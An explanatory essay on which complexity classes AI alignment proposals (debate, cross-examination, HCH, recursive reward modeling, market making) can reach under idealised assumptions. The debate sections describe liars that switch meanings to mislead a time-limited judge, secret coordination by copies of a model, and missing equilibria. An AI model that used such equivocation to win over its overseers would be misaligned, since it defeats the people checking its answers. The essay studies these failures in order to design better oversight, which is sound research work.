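# Which complexity classes debate, HCH and related alignment proposals can reach

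## How a complexity class can measure an alignment proposal

Comparing alignment proposals by complexity class is a way to ask how far each could take an AI system beyond the people who train it. Here, an alignment proposal is a method for training a model to give honest and useful answers. A complexity class is a set of problems grouped by how the resources needed to solve them, such as time or memory, grow with the size of the input. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced this approach for a single proposal, and *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) extended it to several.

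Such a measure is needed because of how people supervise AI. For some tasks, such as labelling an image or picking up a block with a robot arm, a person can show the model what to do. For others, such as a robot doing a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise success. Irving and colleagues were concerned with harder tasks, where a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even with an explanation. For example, only a player roughly as good as a strong Go program can judge its moves. If people reward such moves by how good they look, the program learns at best to make moves that look good.

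To reason about these tasks mathematically, Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm, H, that reads a statement and returns one bit, true or false. H can be any algorithm that runs in polynomial time (defined below), and the analyst may choose a different H for each problem. The models have unlimited computing power, so the only limit on them is the training signal that H supplies. The question is then which problems the models can be trained to answer correctly using only rewards from H. Irving and colleagues call the results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything the theory allows.

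### The classes, from P to R

Complexity theorists mostly study decision problems, which have a yes or no answer for every input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on the worst input of length n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of decision problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. One problem in P, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, is deciding whether two numbers have no common divisor except 1. Euclid's method of repeated division does this for two 400-digit numbers in at most 2,000 divisions. By contrast, the crudest way to factor a number is to divide it by every smaller number, which takes time exponential in the length of the input. Each extra digit multiplies the work by ten, so no computer will ever finish factoring a 400-digit number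 this way.

NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an everyday case in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, a matter of looking up 44,850 pairs. Finding one is hard, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups. (In the formal version the size of the group is part of the input. Classes describe growth, and for a group size fixed at 300 the search is technically polynomial, with an absurd exponent.)

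PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A program can explore every line of play, erasing each before it starts the next, so it may take exponential time but needs only polynomial memory. EXP contains the problems solvable in exponential time. The usual example is deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in chess on an n×n board. Without a turn limit, a game can last exponentially many moves, so a program can no longer store a whole line of play in polynomial memory.

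NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP. Its problems are those whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time. One example is the friendship problem for a network with exponentially many members, described by a small circuit that takes two membership numbers and outputs whether those members are friends. The group to be found may be exponentially large, in which case writing down its members takes exponential time. R contains all decidable problems, which are those that some program always answers correctly in finite time. The problem of whether a program of length n halts within 2^(2^(2^n)) steps is in R, because running the program for that long gives the answer. Alan Turing proved that the problem of whether a program ever halts is not in R.

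Each class contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP ⊆ NEXP ⊆ R

Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program can solve it without being given a proof, and EXP is inside NEXP for the same reason. NP is inside PSPACE because a program can try every possible short proof in polynomial memory, reusing the same space for each. PSPACE is inside EXP because a machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many possible states and would loop forever if it repeated one, so it must finish in exponential time. NEXP is inside R because a program can try all exponentially long proofs in finite time.

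Much less is known about which of these inclusions are strict, meaning that the larger class contains a problem the smaller one lacks. The time hierarchy theorem, proved in 1965, shows that a computer given enough extra time can always solve more problems. P is therefore strictly smaller than EXP, so at least one of the three steps between them is strict, but nobody has proved which. Versions of the same argument show that NP is strictly smaller than NEXP, and NEXP than R. Nobody has ruled out that PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are all the same class.

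AI systems settled many open problems in complexity theory during 2026, so a statement of this kind needs a date. On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in which computations use only additions and multiplications. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this doesn't change the chain above, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones and the proof supplies no technique for handling the full power of computation. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, also mentions that the two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a central NP problem takes exponential time. That problem therefore has surprisingly fast algorithms, though still not polynomial ones. OpenAI's October result L = RL = BPL, discussed in Computational Complexity's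 *Complexity and Lean* (2026), concerns small classes inside P.

P versus NP was still open on December 3, when Fortnow wrote that no proof would come in Fortnow's lifetime "by man or machine". A week earlier, Aaronson had predicted in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Such a proof would also separate P from PSPACE. It would not settle whether PSPACE, EXP and NEXP differ from one another, and most of the comparison between alignment proposals depends on those three classes.

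### What it means for a proposal to access a class

Hubinger generalised the assumptions behind debate to any training scheme. First, the human H runs in polynomial time and can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing harder. Second, the training procedure and the models it produces are arbitrarily strong. Third, H has oracle access to the models during training. An oracle is a black box that answers a question in one step, so H can ask the model M a question and use the reply, spending time only on writing the question and reading the reply.

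The third assumption puzzled some readers of the post, but it matters more than it seems to. In several of Hubinger's proofs, H asks M a question and copies the answer. If M's computing time counted toward H's, that step might take exponential time, and H would no longer be a polynomial-time algorithm. After rereading the proofs and talking to Hubinger, one reader concluded that they work only if H has oracle access to M. "Polynomial time" therefore limits only the work H does itself, and H and M together may solve problems far outside P.

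Now suppose that a proposal trains M, with H supplying the training signal, and write Opt(H) for the set of models that cannot do any better at the training game given H's strategy. Write ℓ(x) for the correct answer to problem ℓ on input x. The proposal *accesses* a complexity class C if

∀ ℓ ∈ C  ∃ H  ∀ M ∈ Opt(H)  ∀ x:  M(x) = ℓ(x)

This means that for every problem in the class, H has a polynomial-time strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly on every input. The strategy may depend on the problem but not on the input, so H can follow one set of instructions for Go and another for chess, but each set must work for every position. If two models are both optimal in training and one of them gives wrong answers, the strategy fails. This is why Hubinger's proof for market making with pointers (short references to texts of any size) ensures that only one equilibrium is possible.

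The definition does not require H to be able to check the answer. Hubinger says that a polynomial-time human who knew the model was optimal would have reason to trust its output, but might be unable to verify it. A commenter on the post observed that the proofs reduce trusting the model to trusting that training has reached the optimum. They offer no guarantee for a model that falls slightly short, which could be wrong on a few inputs or on most of them. Hubinger also notes that debate reaches PSPACE under optimal play, but only NP if one counts just the problems whose answers H can verify.

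### Imitation and the single checked answer

Imitation learning is the simplest case. Developers train M to reproduce the answers that H gives alone, so an optimal M agrees with H on every question. For any problem in P, H can run the algorithm that solves it and M will copy the results, so imitation accesses P. It reaches nothing beyond P, despite M's unlimited computing power, because a perfect copy of a polynomial-time algorithm solves only the problems that the algorithm solves. Irving and colleagues allow that in practice a model can do slightly better than a person by averaging out the person's unsystematic errors.

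The scheme reaches NP if H judges answers instead of supplying them. M reads the question q and produces a candidate proof x, and it earns a reward if H's check, H(q, x), succeeds. Irving and colleagues write this class of questions as ∃x. H(q, x), "there is an x that H accepts", and identify it with reinforcement learning by a single agent. In the friendship problem, M would submit a list of names and H would look up the pairs. An unlimited model finds a suitable group whenever one exists, so at the optimum H's check succeeds exactly when the true answer is yes.

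H has better evidence for a "yes" than for a "no". M backs a "yes" with a list of names, which is good evidence whether or not M is optimal. When M fails to produce a list, H can believe the "no" by assuming that M is a perfect searcher and would have found a group if there had been one, so even this modest scheme relies on M's optimality for its "no" answers.

Getting beyond NP requires richer training. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. Amplification trains a model to match what a human would answer with the model's help, so the target is H(q, M) instead of imitation's H(q). Recursive reward modeling trains a reward model on human evaluations made with the help of previously trained agents, then uses it to train the next agent. In market making, one model predicts what the human will conclude while another seeks arguments that change the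 prediction. These proposals provably access classes from PSPACE, for basic debate, up to R, for amplification and market making with pointers.

### Lower bounds and what they can rank

The proofs behind such a list do not establish which proposal is strongest, because they give only lower bounds. Proving that a proposal accesses a class means giving a strategy for H that works for each problem in the class, which shows that the proposal reaches at least that far. An upper bound would require proving that no strategy works for some harder problem. Hubinger's post contains no proofs of upper bounds, and he warns that the proposals could be stronger than their listed places.

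The first version of the list placed amplification at PSPACE and market making higher, at EXP. In the comments, a reader sketched a strategy that lets amplification reach EXP too. Hubinger, who had already been working on a similar proof, agreed. Market making had seemed stronger because nobody had yet written down a better strategy for amplification.

The simplest schemes have known upper bounds. Imitation reaches exactly P, and the single checked answer reaches exactly NP. Basic debate reaches exactly PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can play through all possible debates, just as it can with turn-limited Go. P is strictly smaller than EXP, so any proposal that accesses EXP can solve problems that imitation cannot. Likewise, any proposal that accesses R can solve problems that basic debate cannot, because PSPACE is strictly smaller than R. A proposal at EXP has no such proven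 advantage over basic debate, since PSPACE and EXP might be equal. Even debate's advantage over imitation depends on P being different from PSPACE, which almost every complexity theorist believes but no one has proved.

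## Debate: from PSPACE to NEXP with cross-examination

In the 2018 version of debate, each model first states its answer. The two then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, in a zero-sum game. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as a claim to test case by case, whereas the complexity results assume perfect play.

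### Why polynomially many statements give PSPACE

Call the debaters Alice, who argues for "yes", and Bob, who argues for "no". If each makes one statement, Alice wins under perfect play when

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge H accepts. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday and Alice says Alaska. H can't confirm this answer by checking it alone, because nothing about Alaska proves that no better place exists. But if H can tell which of any two places is better, Bob can win by naming a better one, so Alice is sure to win only if she names the best place.

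Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. Level n of the polynomial hierarchy, written ΣₙP, consists of the problems that can be expressed with n alternating quantifiers of this kind, starting with "there is". P is level 0 and NP is level 1. A debate with a fixed number n of statements therefore solves exactly the problems at level n. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE.

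Irving and colleagues take that last step from a textbook theorem, but one can also prove it directly as a debate. Take any program that solves a problem in polynomial memory. Its complete state at any moment fits into a statement of polynomial length. Such a program finishes in exponential time, say within 2ᵏ steps for some polynomial k. Alice claims that it ends in a "yes" state. H cannot run the program for that long, so the debate goes as follows:

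1. Alice gives the state of the program halfway through.
2. Bob says which half of the computation he disputes.
3. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single step remains, and H carries out that step.

If Alice's claim about a stretch of the computation is false, her claim about at least one half is also false, whatever midpoint she names. If her claim about the whole stretch is true, she can name the real midpoint, and her claims about both halves will be true. After k rounds, H therefore finds a correct step exactly when Alice's original claim was true.

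Twenty halvings settle a dispute about a simulation of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps, and doubling the length adds one more round. The method requires that Alice be able to state each midpoint in full and that the simulation be deterministic, since two honest debaters could disagree about the outcome of a coin toss.

### A debate about prime numbers

Halving also works for counting. Suppose Alice claims there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). She must split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes.

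| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's division | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9 | 8 | 5 in 1–10, 4 in 11–20 | 1–10 |
| 1–10 | 5 | 4 | 3 in 1–5, 2 in 6–10 | 6–10 |
| 6–10 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 6–8, 1 in 9–10 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 9, 0 at 10 | 9 |

Alice now has to claim that 9 is prime. H finds that 9 = 3 × 3, and Bob wins. H has done four additions and tested one number. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but if her halves add up to her total, one of them contains the error, and if they don't, H notices at once. If she had started with the correct count, 8, Bob would have had nothing false to dispute.

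For primes up to a 400-digit number, the same debate takes about 1,330 halvings. Counting the primes one by one would take far too long, and even the fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly as many steps as the square root of that number. The debaters need to know the counts, which requires the unlimited computing power that the theorem grants them.

The debate stays short because it follows only one branch of the argument. H never sees the whole tree of ranges, which is the full reason for the answer. Following one branch also makes debate stricter than ordinary discussion. A debater that changes its answer midway loses, even if the new answer is better, because the opponent has already refuted the first one.

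### Why plain debate stops at PSPACE

The matching upper bound comes from a program that searches through every possible debate. It fills in a transcript up to the last statement, tries each possible last statement, and runs H to see whether the player whose turn it is can win. It then goes back one statement, changes it, and repeats. If a debate has m statements of b bits each, the search may go through 2ᵐᵇ transcripts, but it only has to store the current one, whether the player at each turn has found a winning move yet, and H's working memory. This takes polynomial space, so no such debate can decide a problem outside PSPACE.

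Barnes, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Writeup*, their 2020 account of debate research at OpenAI, that the PSPACE limit comes from the judge. The transcript can be no longer than the judge can read, and searching through the possible debates takes no more memory than storing the transcript.

This mathematics was not new in 2018. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes a 1981 theorem by Chandra and colleagues that two players with unlimited computing power who "argue" before a polynomial-time referee can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Theorists later replaced one player with coin tosses, or let the referee read only a few bits of the transcript, and still got PSPACE, so the result does not depend on the details of Irving and colleagues' game. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*,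 revisit how little the referee needs to read, with human judges in mind.

### Why a single prover is not enough

Bob may seem unnecessary, because one model is enough to reach PSPACE. In an interactive proof, an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power answers questions from a polynomial-time verifier, who may toss coins. The verifier must reject a false claim with high probability. IP is the class of problems that have such proofs. Around 1990, work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, and then by Shamir, established that IP = PSPACE.

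The proof turns logic into arithmetic by writing 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which is x + y − xy. These polynomials agree with the logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also have values at other points. For example, x + y − xy equals −23 at x = 5 and y = 7.

The verifier uses those other points to catch a lying prover. Suppose the prover claims that "x or y" is true for all four combinations of x and y, when it is true for only three. All arithmetic is modulo 101. The verifier asks for the sum over both values of y, as a polynomial in x. The correct answer is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To defend a total of 4, the prover must send a different line, such as 2x + 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so if the verifier picks x at random from 0 to 100, the prover will almost certainly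 have to defend a false value there. Repeating the step for y leaves a single value of x + y − xy, which the verifier computes itself. The prover gets away with the lie with probability at most 2/101, and a larger modulus makes this chance negligible. Shamir extended the method from counting to the alternating formulas of PSPACE.

The verifier cannot carry out its last step if a person's judgement replaces "x or y". A person can read a clause of a contract and say whether it is fair, but the last step requires the value of that judgement at a point where the bits that spell out the clause have become numbers like 5 and 7. No clause corresponds to that point, and nobody has a formula for the person's judgement that would supply the value.

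A result relativises if it still holds when every party can consult the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Before anyone had proved the theorem, Fortnow and Sipser had constructed an oracle relative to which some problems whose "no" answers have short proofs have no interactive proof. Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, attributes this failure to the algebra in the proof. The theorem still holds for oracles that also supply the values of a suitable polynomial, so that the verifier can look up its values at points like 5 and 7.

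Debate needs no algebra. H can consult the oracle while judging, and so can the program that searches through all debates, while the alternation of "there is" and "for every" stays the same. Fortnow explains that a program with polynomial memory must be limited to questions of polynomial length, because it could otherwise ask questions that no polynomial-time judge has time to write down. This limit excludes nothing of interest when the oracle is a human.

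### A partial return to one prover

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute holds that an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, accept this aim but want to remove the second debater. Debate assumes that two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful, which they doubt is realistic.

The prover is limited to polynomial time, and the verifier is much faster and may ask the oracle only a few questions. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no such system can verify every computation that uses an oracle. If the output depends on each of a thousand oracle answers and one of them is wrong, a verifier that checks a few hundred can easily miss it.

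Chen and colleagues get around this for robust computations, in which a small fraction of wrong oracle answers never changes the output. For example, a computation might use 10,000 human judgements and tolerate errors in 1% of them. In the fastest version, the prover sends a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the full list of questions and answers, and proves that the computation gives the claimed output with those answers. The verifier then picks entries at random and puts those questions to a person. Up to 100 wrong answers don't affect the output, and if there are more, 300 checks will find at least one about 95% of the time. This version is secure only against provers with polynomial computing power, but slower versions are secure against any prover.

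The second result needs only one oracle query, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to polynomials that encode the questions and answers, and the verifier compares them with the oracle at a random point. Anyone can convert a database into such an oracle, but a person's judgement does not come in that form, so the robust case matters more for human oversight.

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption, because human judgement is already error-prone and one can ask several people and take the majority. This works for scattered mistakes but much less well for a single fatal one, as in their own opening example of a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. With 1,000 passages and 11 opinions on each, six wrong opinions about one passage are enough to flip the verdict. Those six are about 0.05% of all the opinions, so random checking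 would take several thousand human judgements, more than reading each passage once. In a debate, Bob, the second debater, names the bad passage and the judge reads only that one, so a second debater is still useful for problems like this, provided that it can find the flaw.

### When a liar can shift the meaning

The prime-counting debate used exact ranges. Suppose Alice had instead said there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the first claim, she can list 2, 3 and 5, and if he disputes the second, she can list 5 and 7. Each claim is defensible alone, but together they count 5 twice. Here Bob can easily ask what "between" means, but this doesn't work when an exact definition would take more words than the debate allows.

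Barnes and colleagues constantly ran into this problem when they had people debate tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics* before judges who did not know the subject. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading. One question concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill; if it includes the air, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning the opponent was not attacking. An honest debater could try to explain the switch, but often failed to do so within 250 characters. Judges couldn't simply penalise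 vagueness, because honest debaters were inevitably vague too.

The theoretical counterpart is a computation whose state is too large for the transcript. Alice can describe the midpoint only in a way that fits many different states. In the first round, Bob can still respond by asking about one bit on which the two halves need different values. A move or two later, the descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Exponentially many possible middle states may fit the first half, and exponentially many may fit the second, even though none fits both. Bob cannot work out which half to dispute with any polynomial number of questions.

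### How cross-examination reaches NEXP

Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to let a debater question a copy of the opponent, restored to the moment when it made a particular statement. The copy hasn't seen any later arguments, so it cannot tailor its answer to them. In the iceberg debate, Bob would ask a copy of Alice whether "the iceberg" includes the air before choosing which step to dispute. If her copies give different answers, he can show the judge the contradiction.

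With this rule, Alice can make claims about an object far too large to write down, and Bob can hold her to all of it. The standard example is a problem called Succinct-SAT. An ordinary satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false values for a set of variables makes every clause of a formula true, where a clause might read "a or not-b or c". In Succinct-SAT the formula has exponentially many clauses, and the input is a small circuit that produces clause number i when given i. Every problem in NEXP translates into this one in polynomial time, so a debate that solves it solves all of NEXP. It can run like this:

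1. Alice claims that the formula has a satisfying assignment.
2. Bob names a clause that he says her assignment violates.
3. H runs the circuit to obtain the clause and asks three copies of Alice, all from the start of the debate, for the values of the three variables, one variable to each copy.
4. Alice wins if the values make the clause true.

If a satisfying assignment exists, Alice can answer from it every time, and Bob has no violated clause to name. If none exists, the values that Alice's copies would give for the variables still form one fixed table, possibly with 2¹⁰⁰ entries, because no copy has seen the clause or the other questions. This table must violate some clause, and Bob names it. A single Alice who saw the clause first could choose values that satisfy it, and then choose other values for the same variables in the next debate.

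Alice might also let each copy answer at random. H can counter this by asking ten fresh copies each question and ruling against her if any of them disagree. Bob picks a clause that is violated by her more frequent answer to each question, so each of the clause's three parts is true at most half the time. To win, she needs all ten copies to make the same part true, which has a probability of at most 3/1,024. The check never rules against an honest Alice, because her copies always agree.

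The argument relativises, because if the circuit queries an oracle, H can query it too, and nothing else changes. This is an advantage over an older way to reach NEXP, in which a verifier questions two provers who cannot communicate but may have agreed on a strategy beforehand. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that result using polynomials, and it fails relative to some oracles. Cross-examination avoids the algebra but needs a stronger assumption, that the opponent plays to win.

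Cross-examination also has a forerunner in game theory. A copy of a debater that cannot see the later debate is like a player with imperfect recall. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) characterised NEXP using games with imperfect information and imperfect recall. Feigenbaum later cautioned that no family of such games is tied to a complexity class as firmly as ordinary debate is to PSPACE. Changing who may question whom, or what a copy remembers, could therefore change which problems the game can decide.

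*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* lists debate with cross-examination at NEXP. PSPACE and NEXP might be equal, so nobody has proved that cross-examination lets debate solve any problem that plain debate can't.

### Secrets and the missing equilibrium

The NEXP argument works only if Bob knows Alice's table. If her copies could agree on a table in secret, and each of 2¹⁰⁰ clauses had a table violating only that clause, Alice could pick one of these tables at random and Bob would have almost no chance of naming the violated clause. Barnes and colleagues therefore assume that each debater, as a copy of the same model, knows everything the other knows. A commenter on their post objected that a model might rationally spend its effort on its own position rather than its opponent's. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their weights, but that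 there was considerable uncertainty about whether anything of this sort would work.

Removing secrets creates a different difficulty because it can leave the players without an equilibrium. Take a formula with two clauses, "a" and "not a". If Alice's copies say that a is true, Bob should dispute the second clause. But if Bob is going to dispute the second clause, Alice's copies should say that a is false, and then Bob should switch to the first. In most games of this kind the players reach an equilibrium by randomising, but Alice's copies cannot toss a shared coin without Bob seeing it, and if they toss separate coins they contradict each other.

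Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates must make the same move or lose and cannot coordinate in secret. The other team can predict and beat any fixed move, and teammates who choose at random match only a third of the time. Barnes and colleagues think the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium, and they warn of strange or unstable behaviour in training.

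This weakens the NEXP result more than it may seem to. The claim that debate accesses a class is about every optimal model, so it is vacuously true if no strategies are optimal against each other. The Succinct-SAT proof avoids this problem by having Alice settle on a complete table before Bob finds the best reply to it. Training that updates both debaters together imposes no such order, so each could keep adapting to the other without Alice ever learning to concede.

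## HCH, recursive reward modeling and market making: EXP, and R with pointers

Amplification trains a single model with no opponent, so it avoids the rock-paper-scissors problem of cross-examination. In the version that *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* calls imitative amplification, developers train M to predict what H would answer with M's help. The loss is

L = −E[log M(H(q, M) | q)]

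where M(a | q) is the probability that M gives answer a to question q, and the average runs over a distribution that includes every possible question. M loses more the less it expected H's answer. The loss is zero only if M gives H's answer with certainty every time:

M(q) = H(q, M) for all q

M appears on both sides of this equation. To answer q, H may ask M other questions, and M's replies are again what H would say with M's help. Unrolling the equation gives a human who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult more copies, without limit. Paul Christiano described this process in 2016 and called it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

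A model that satisfies the equation is called a fixed point. If every chain of questions ends at one that H can answer alone, there is only one fixed point on those questions, because H's answers at the ends determine all the others. If the questions go in a circle, there may be many fixed points. Suppose H answers "what is 100 + 100?" by asking M "what is 2 × 100?", and answers the second question by asking M the first. M can output 200 both times or 150 both times, and the loss is zero either way. A reader gave this example under an earlier post, *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020). Hubinger warned in the same discussion that the process that selects among the fixed points could have a lot of power over the result.

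### From whole tapes to single cells

In weak HCH, the copies exchange only text of polynomial length. Hubinger's first proof, published on 16 July 2020, has them simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has finitely many states and a head that sits on one cell of a long tape. At each step, the head reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol, and moves by at most one cell. A finite list of rules determines each step from the symbol read and the machine's current state.

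Each copy of H receives the machine's state and the whole tape, carries out one step, and passes the new state and tape to M. The copy that sees the machine stop answers "accept" or "reject", and every earlier copy repeats that answer. The chain may be exponentially long, but each copy only has to rewrite the tape with one cell changed. If M answers correctly for tapes that are i steps from the end, H's strategy makes it answer correctly for tapes that are i + 1 steps from the end, so by induction an optimal M answers correctly for the starting tape. The proof as written starts the machine on an empty tape, but H can copy the input from the question. The tape must fit into a message, so this strategy works only for machines that use polynomial memory, which means it reaches PSPACE.

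A machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps may fill almost 2¹⁰⁰ cells, too many for any copy to write down. The reader who sketched an EXP strategy for amplification in the comments avoided this by having H ask about one cell at one time. A time below 2¹⁰⁰ takes at most 100 binary digits to write. Hubinger published his own version of the proof on 22 July. It numbers cells by their distance from the head, so the numbers shift whenever the head moves. As written, it also returns the old symbol for a cell that the head has just overwritten. This error is easy to fix, but the reader's version is simpler because it gives each cell a permanent number.

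Take a machine that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s. It starts in state E, for even. At each digit it crosses the digit out and moves right, switching between E and O (odd) if the digit was a 1. At the first blank cell it stops, and accepts if it is in state E. On the input 11, it runs as follows:

| Time | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, head in state E | 1 | blank |
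| 1 | × | 1, head in state O | blank |
| 2 | × | × | blank, head in state E |
| 3 | × | × | blank, head has accepted |

Each question to M is about one entry. H can read any entry at time 0 from the input. For any later entry, H asks M for the same cell and its two neighbours one step earlier, since the head moves at most one cell per step.

To learn whether the machine accepts, H asks for cell 3 at time 3:

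1. The copy that receives this question asks about cells 2, 3 and 4 at time 2. It learns that the head was on cell 3, which was blank, in state E, so the machine accepts.
2. The copy asked about cell 3 at time 2 learns that the head was on cell 2 at time 1, reading a 1 in state O. The head therefore moved to cell 3 in state E.
3. The copy asked about cell 2 at time 1 learns that the head was on cell 1 at time 0, reading a 1 in state E. The head therefore moved to cell 2 in state O.
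4. The copies asked about time 0 read their answers from the input.

The same strategy works for any machine that runs in exponential time. If the machine always finishes within 2ᵏ steps, for some polynomial k, H can ask about time 2ᵏ and treat the machine as unchanged after it stops, without knowing when that happens. H must know where the head will be, so we first modify the machine to return to cell 1 before it stops. Weak HCH therefore accesses EXP.

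The small example involves 40 questions counting repeats, with only 16 of them distinct. For a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the full tree would contain more than 3 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ questions, but only about 2²⁰⁰ different ones.

### How much further weak HCH can go

The limited number of possible questions gives an upper bound for weak HCH. Suppose that no message is longer than m bits, where m is a fixed polynomial in the length of the original question. There are then fewer than 2ᵐ⁺¹ possible questions. A program can go through all of them repeatedly, running H on each one and recording its answer once every reply that H needs has been recorded. Each pass adds at least one answer until no more can be added, so the program needs at most 2ᵐ⁺¹ passes and exponential time in total. If the recursion from the original question ends, the program will have found the answer to that question. Under these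 conditions weak HCH reaches exactly EXP.

Circular questions might take it further. H could answer "what is the value of variable 7?" by asking M the same question, so M can give any value. H could then check each clause of a formula by asking M about its variables, and contradict M's prediction whenever the values violate the clause. M has zero loss only if its values satisfy the whole formula, which can be exponentially long, as in Succinct-SAT. This lets H handle any problem for which both the "yes" and the "no" answers have exponentially long proofs. That class contains EXP, and nobody knows whether it is larger. In practice, M would have to find a satisfying assignment by chance during training, with no simpler questions to learn from first.

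Limiting the depth of the recursion weakens HCH. If chains of questions can be only polynomially long, a program can explore them one at a time, storing only the current chain, so it needs only polynomial memory. HCH can still reach PSPACE by halving the computation, as in debate. H can ask M what the machine's state and tape will be after half of the run, and then what they will be after the same number of steps again. Weak HCH of polynomial depth therefore reaches the same class as plain debate.

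How one measures H's time matters even more. The EXP bound assumes that every copy has time polynomial in the length of the *original* question. If each copy instead has time polynomial in the length of the question it has just received, it can pass on a slightly longer tape than it was given. Hubinger's first strategy would then work for any machine that eventually stops, and weak HCH would decide everything in R. Later copies would have to read arbitrarily long messages, so H would no longer resemble a person with limited time.

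### Rewards in place of imitation

In approval-based amplification, H scores M's answers. H can answer the question with M's help, then give M's answer a higher score the closer it is to H's own. An exact match scores highest, so an optimal M satisfies the same equation as before, M(q) = H(q, M), and this proposal also accesses EXP. H can compute the distance between the two answers because both have polynomial length.

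The same idea works for recursive reward modeling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* for tasks whose results people cannot evaluate unaided. In plain reward modeling, a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict this feedback, and the agent trains to maximise the predicted reward. In the recursive version, each agent helps the user evaluate the next. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, the user could rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and track how the characters develop. The user also trains these assistants by reward modeling, and their tasks are easier than writing the novel.

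*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* credits that paper with a proof that recursive reward modeling accesses NP. In fact, Leike and colleagues compare only plain reward modeling to NP, because there the user checks a single proposed behaviour. For the recursive version they give a stronger comparison. With two agents, one proposes a behaviour x and the other responds with an assisting behaviour y, which corresponds to

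∃x ∀y: φ(x, y)

where φ is the user's evaluation. At depth k, they compare the scheme to formulas with k alternating quantifiers. With polynomial limits on the behaviours and the evaluation, this is the level of the polynomial hierarchy that debate reaches with k statements. They present it as an analogy and don't prove that training can produce the required agents.

Hubinger's proof simplifies recursive reward modeling so that it behaves like amplification. Each episode is a single action, the reward model learns to reproduce H's evaluation exactly, and H rewards the agent for giving an answer close to the one H would give with the agent's help. The result was PSPACE in the first post and EXP after the correction.

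The agent in this proof is its own assistant, whereas Leike and colleagues describe a sequence in which each agent helps train a more capable one. If developers trained the agents one after another, k agents would allow recursion to depth k. By the depth argument above, polynomially many agents would reach PSPACE, and the cell-by-cell strategy for EXP could need exponentially many. Leike and colleagues also suggest training all the agents jointly, possibly with shared parameters, which is closer to what Hubinger's proof requires. They note that one could argue by induction that the whole sequence is aligned, but only if each agent's errors do not lead to larger errors in the next. The EXP proof avoids this problem by assuming that M makes no errors.

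### Market making

Market making trains two models, M and Adv. M predicts what H will conclude about a question, and Adv earns a reward for producing an argument that moves M's prediction as far as possible. M updates its prediction, Adv adds another argument, and this repeats until the predictions stop changing. H then reads the arguments and gives a verdict, and M's loss measures how well it predicted that verdict at each step. After training, developers keep M and discard Adv.

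*AI safety via market making* explains this with a prediction market, in which M's prediction is the price and Adv is a trader. Suppose a share that pays $1 if H concludes "yes" costs 50 cents. A trader who knows an argument that would raise the probability of "yes" to 80% can buy two shares for $1, present the argument, and hold shares worth $1.60 on average. If the price then stays at 80 cents while traders are free to look for arguments, they can't find one that would move it.

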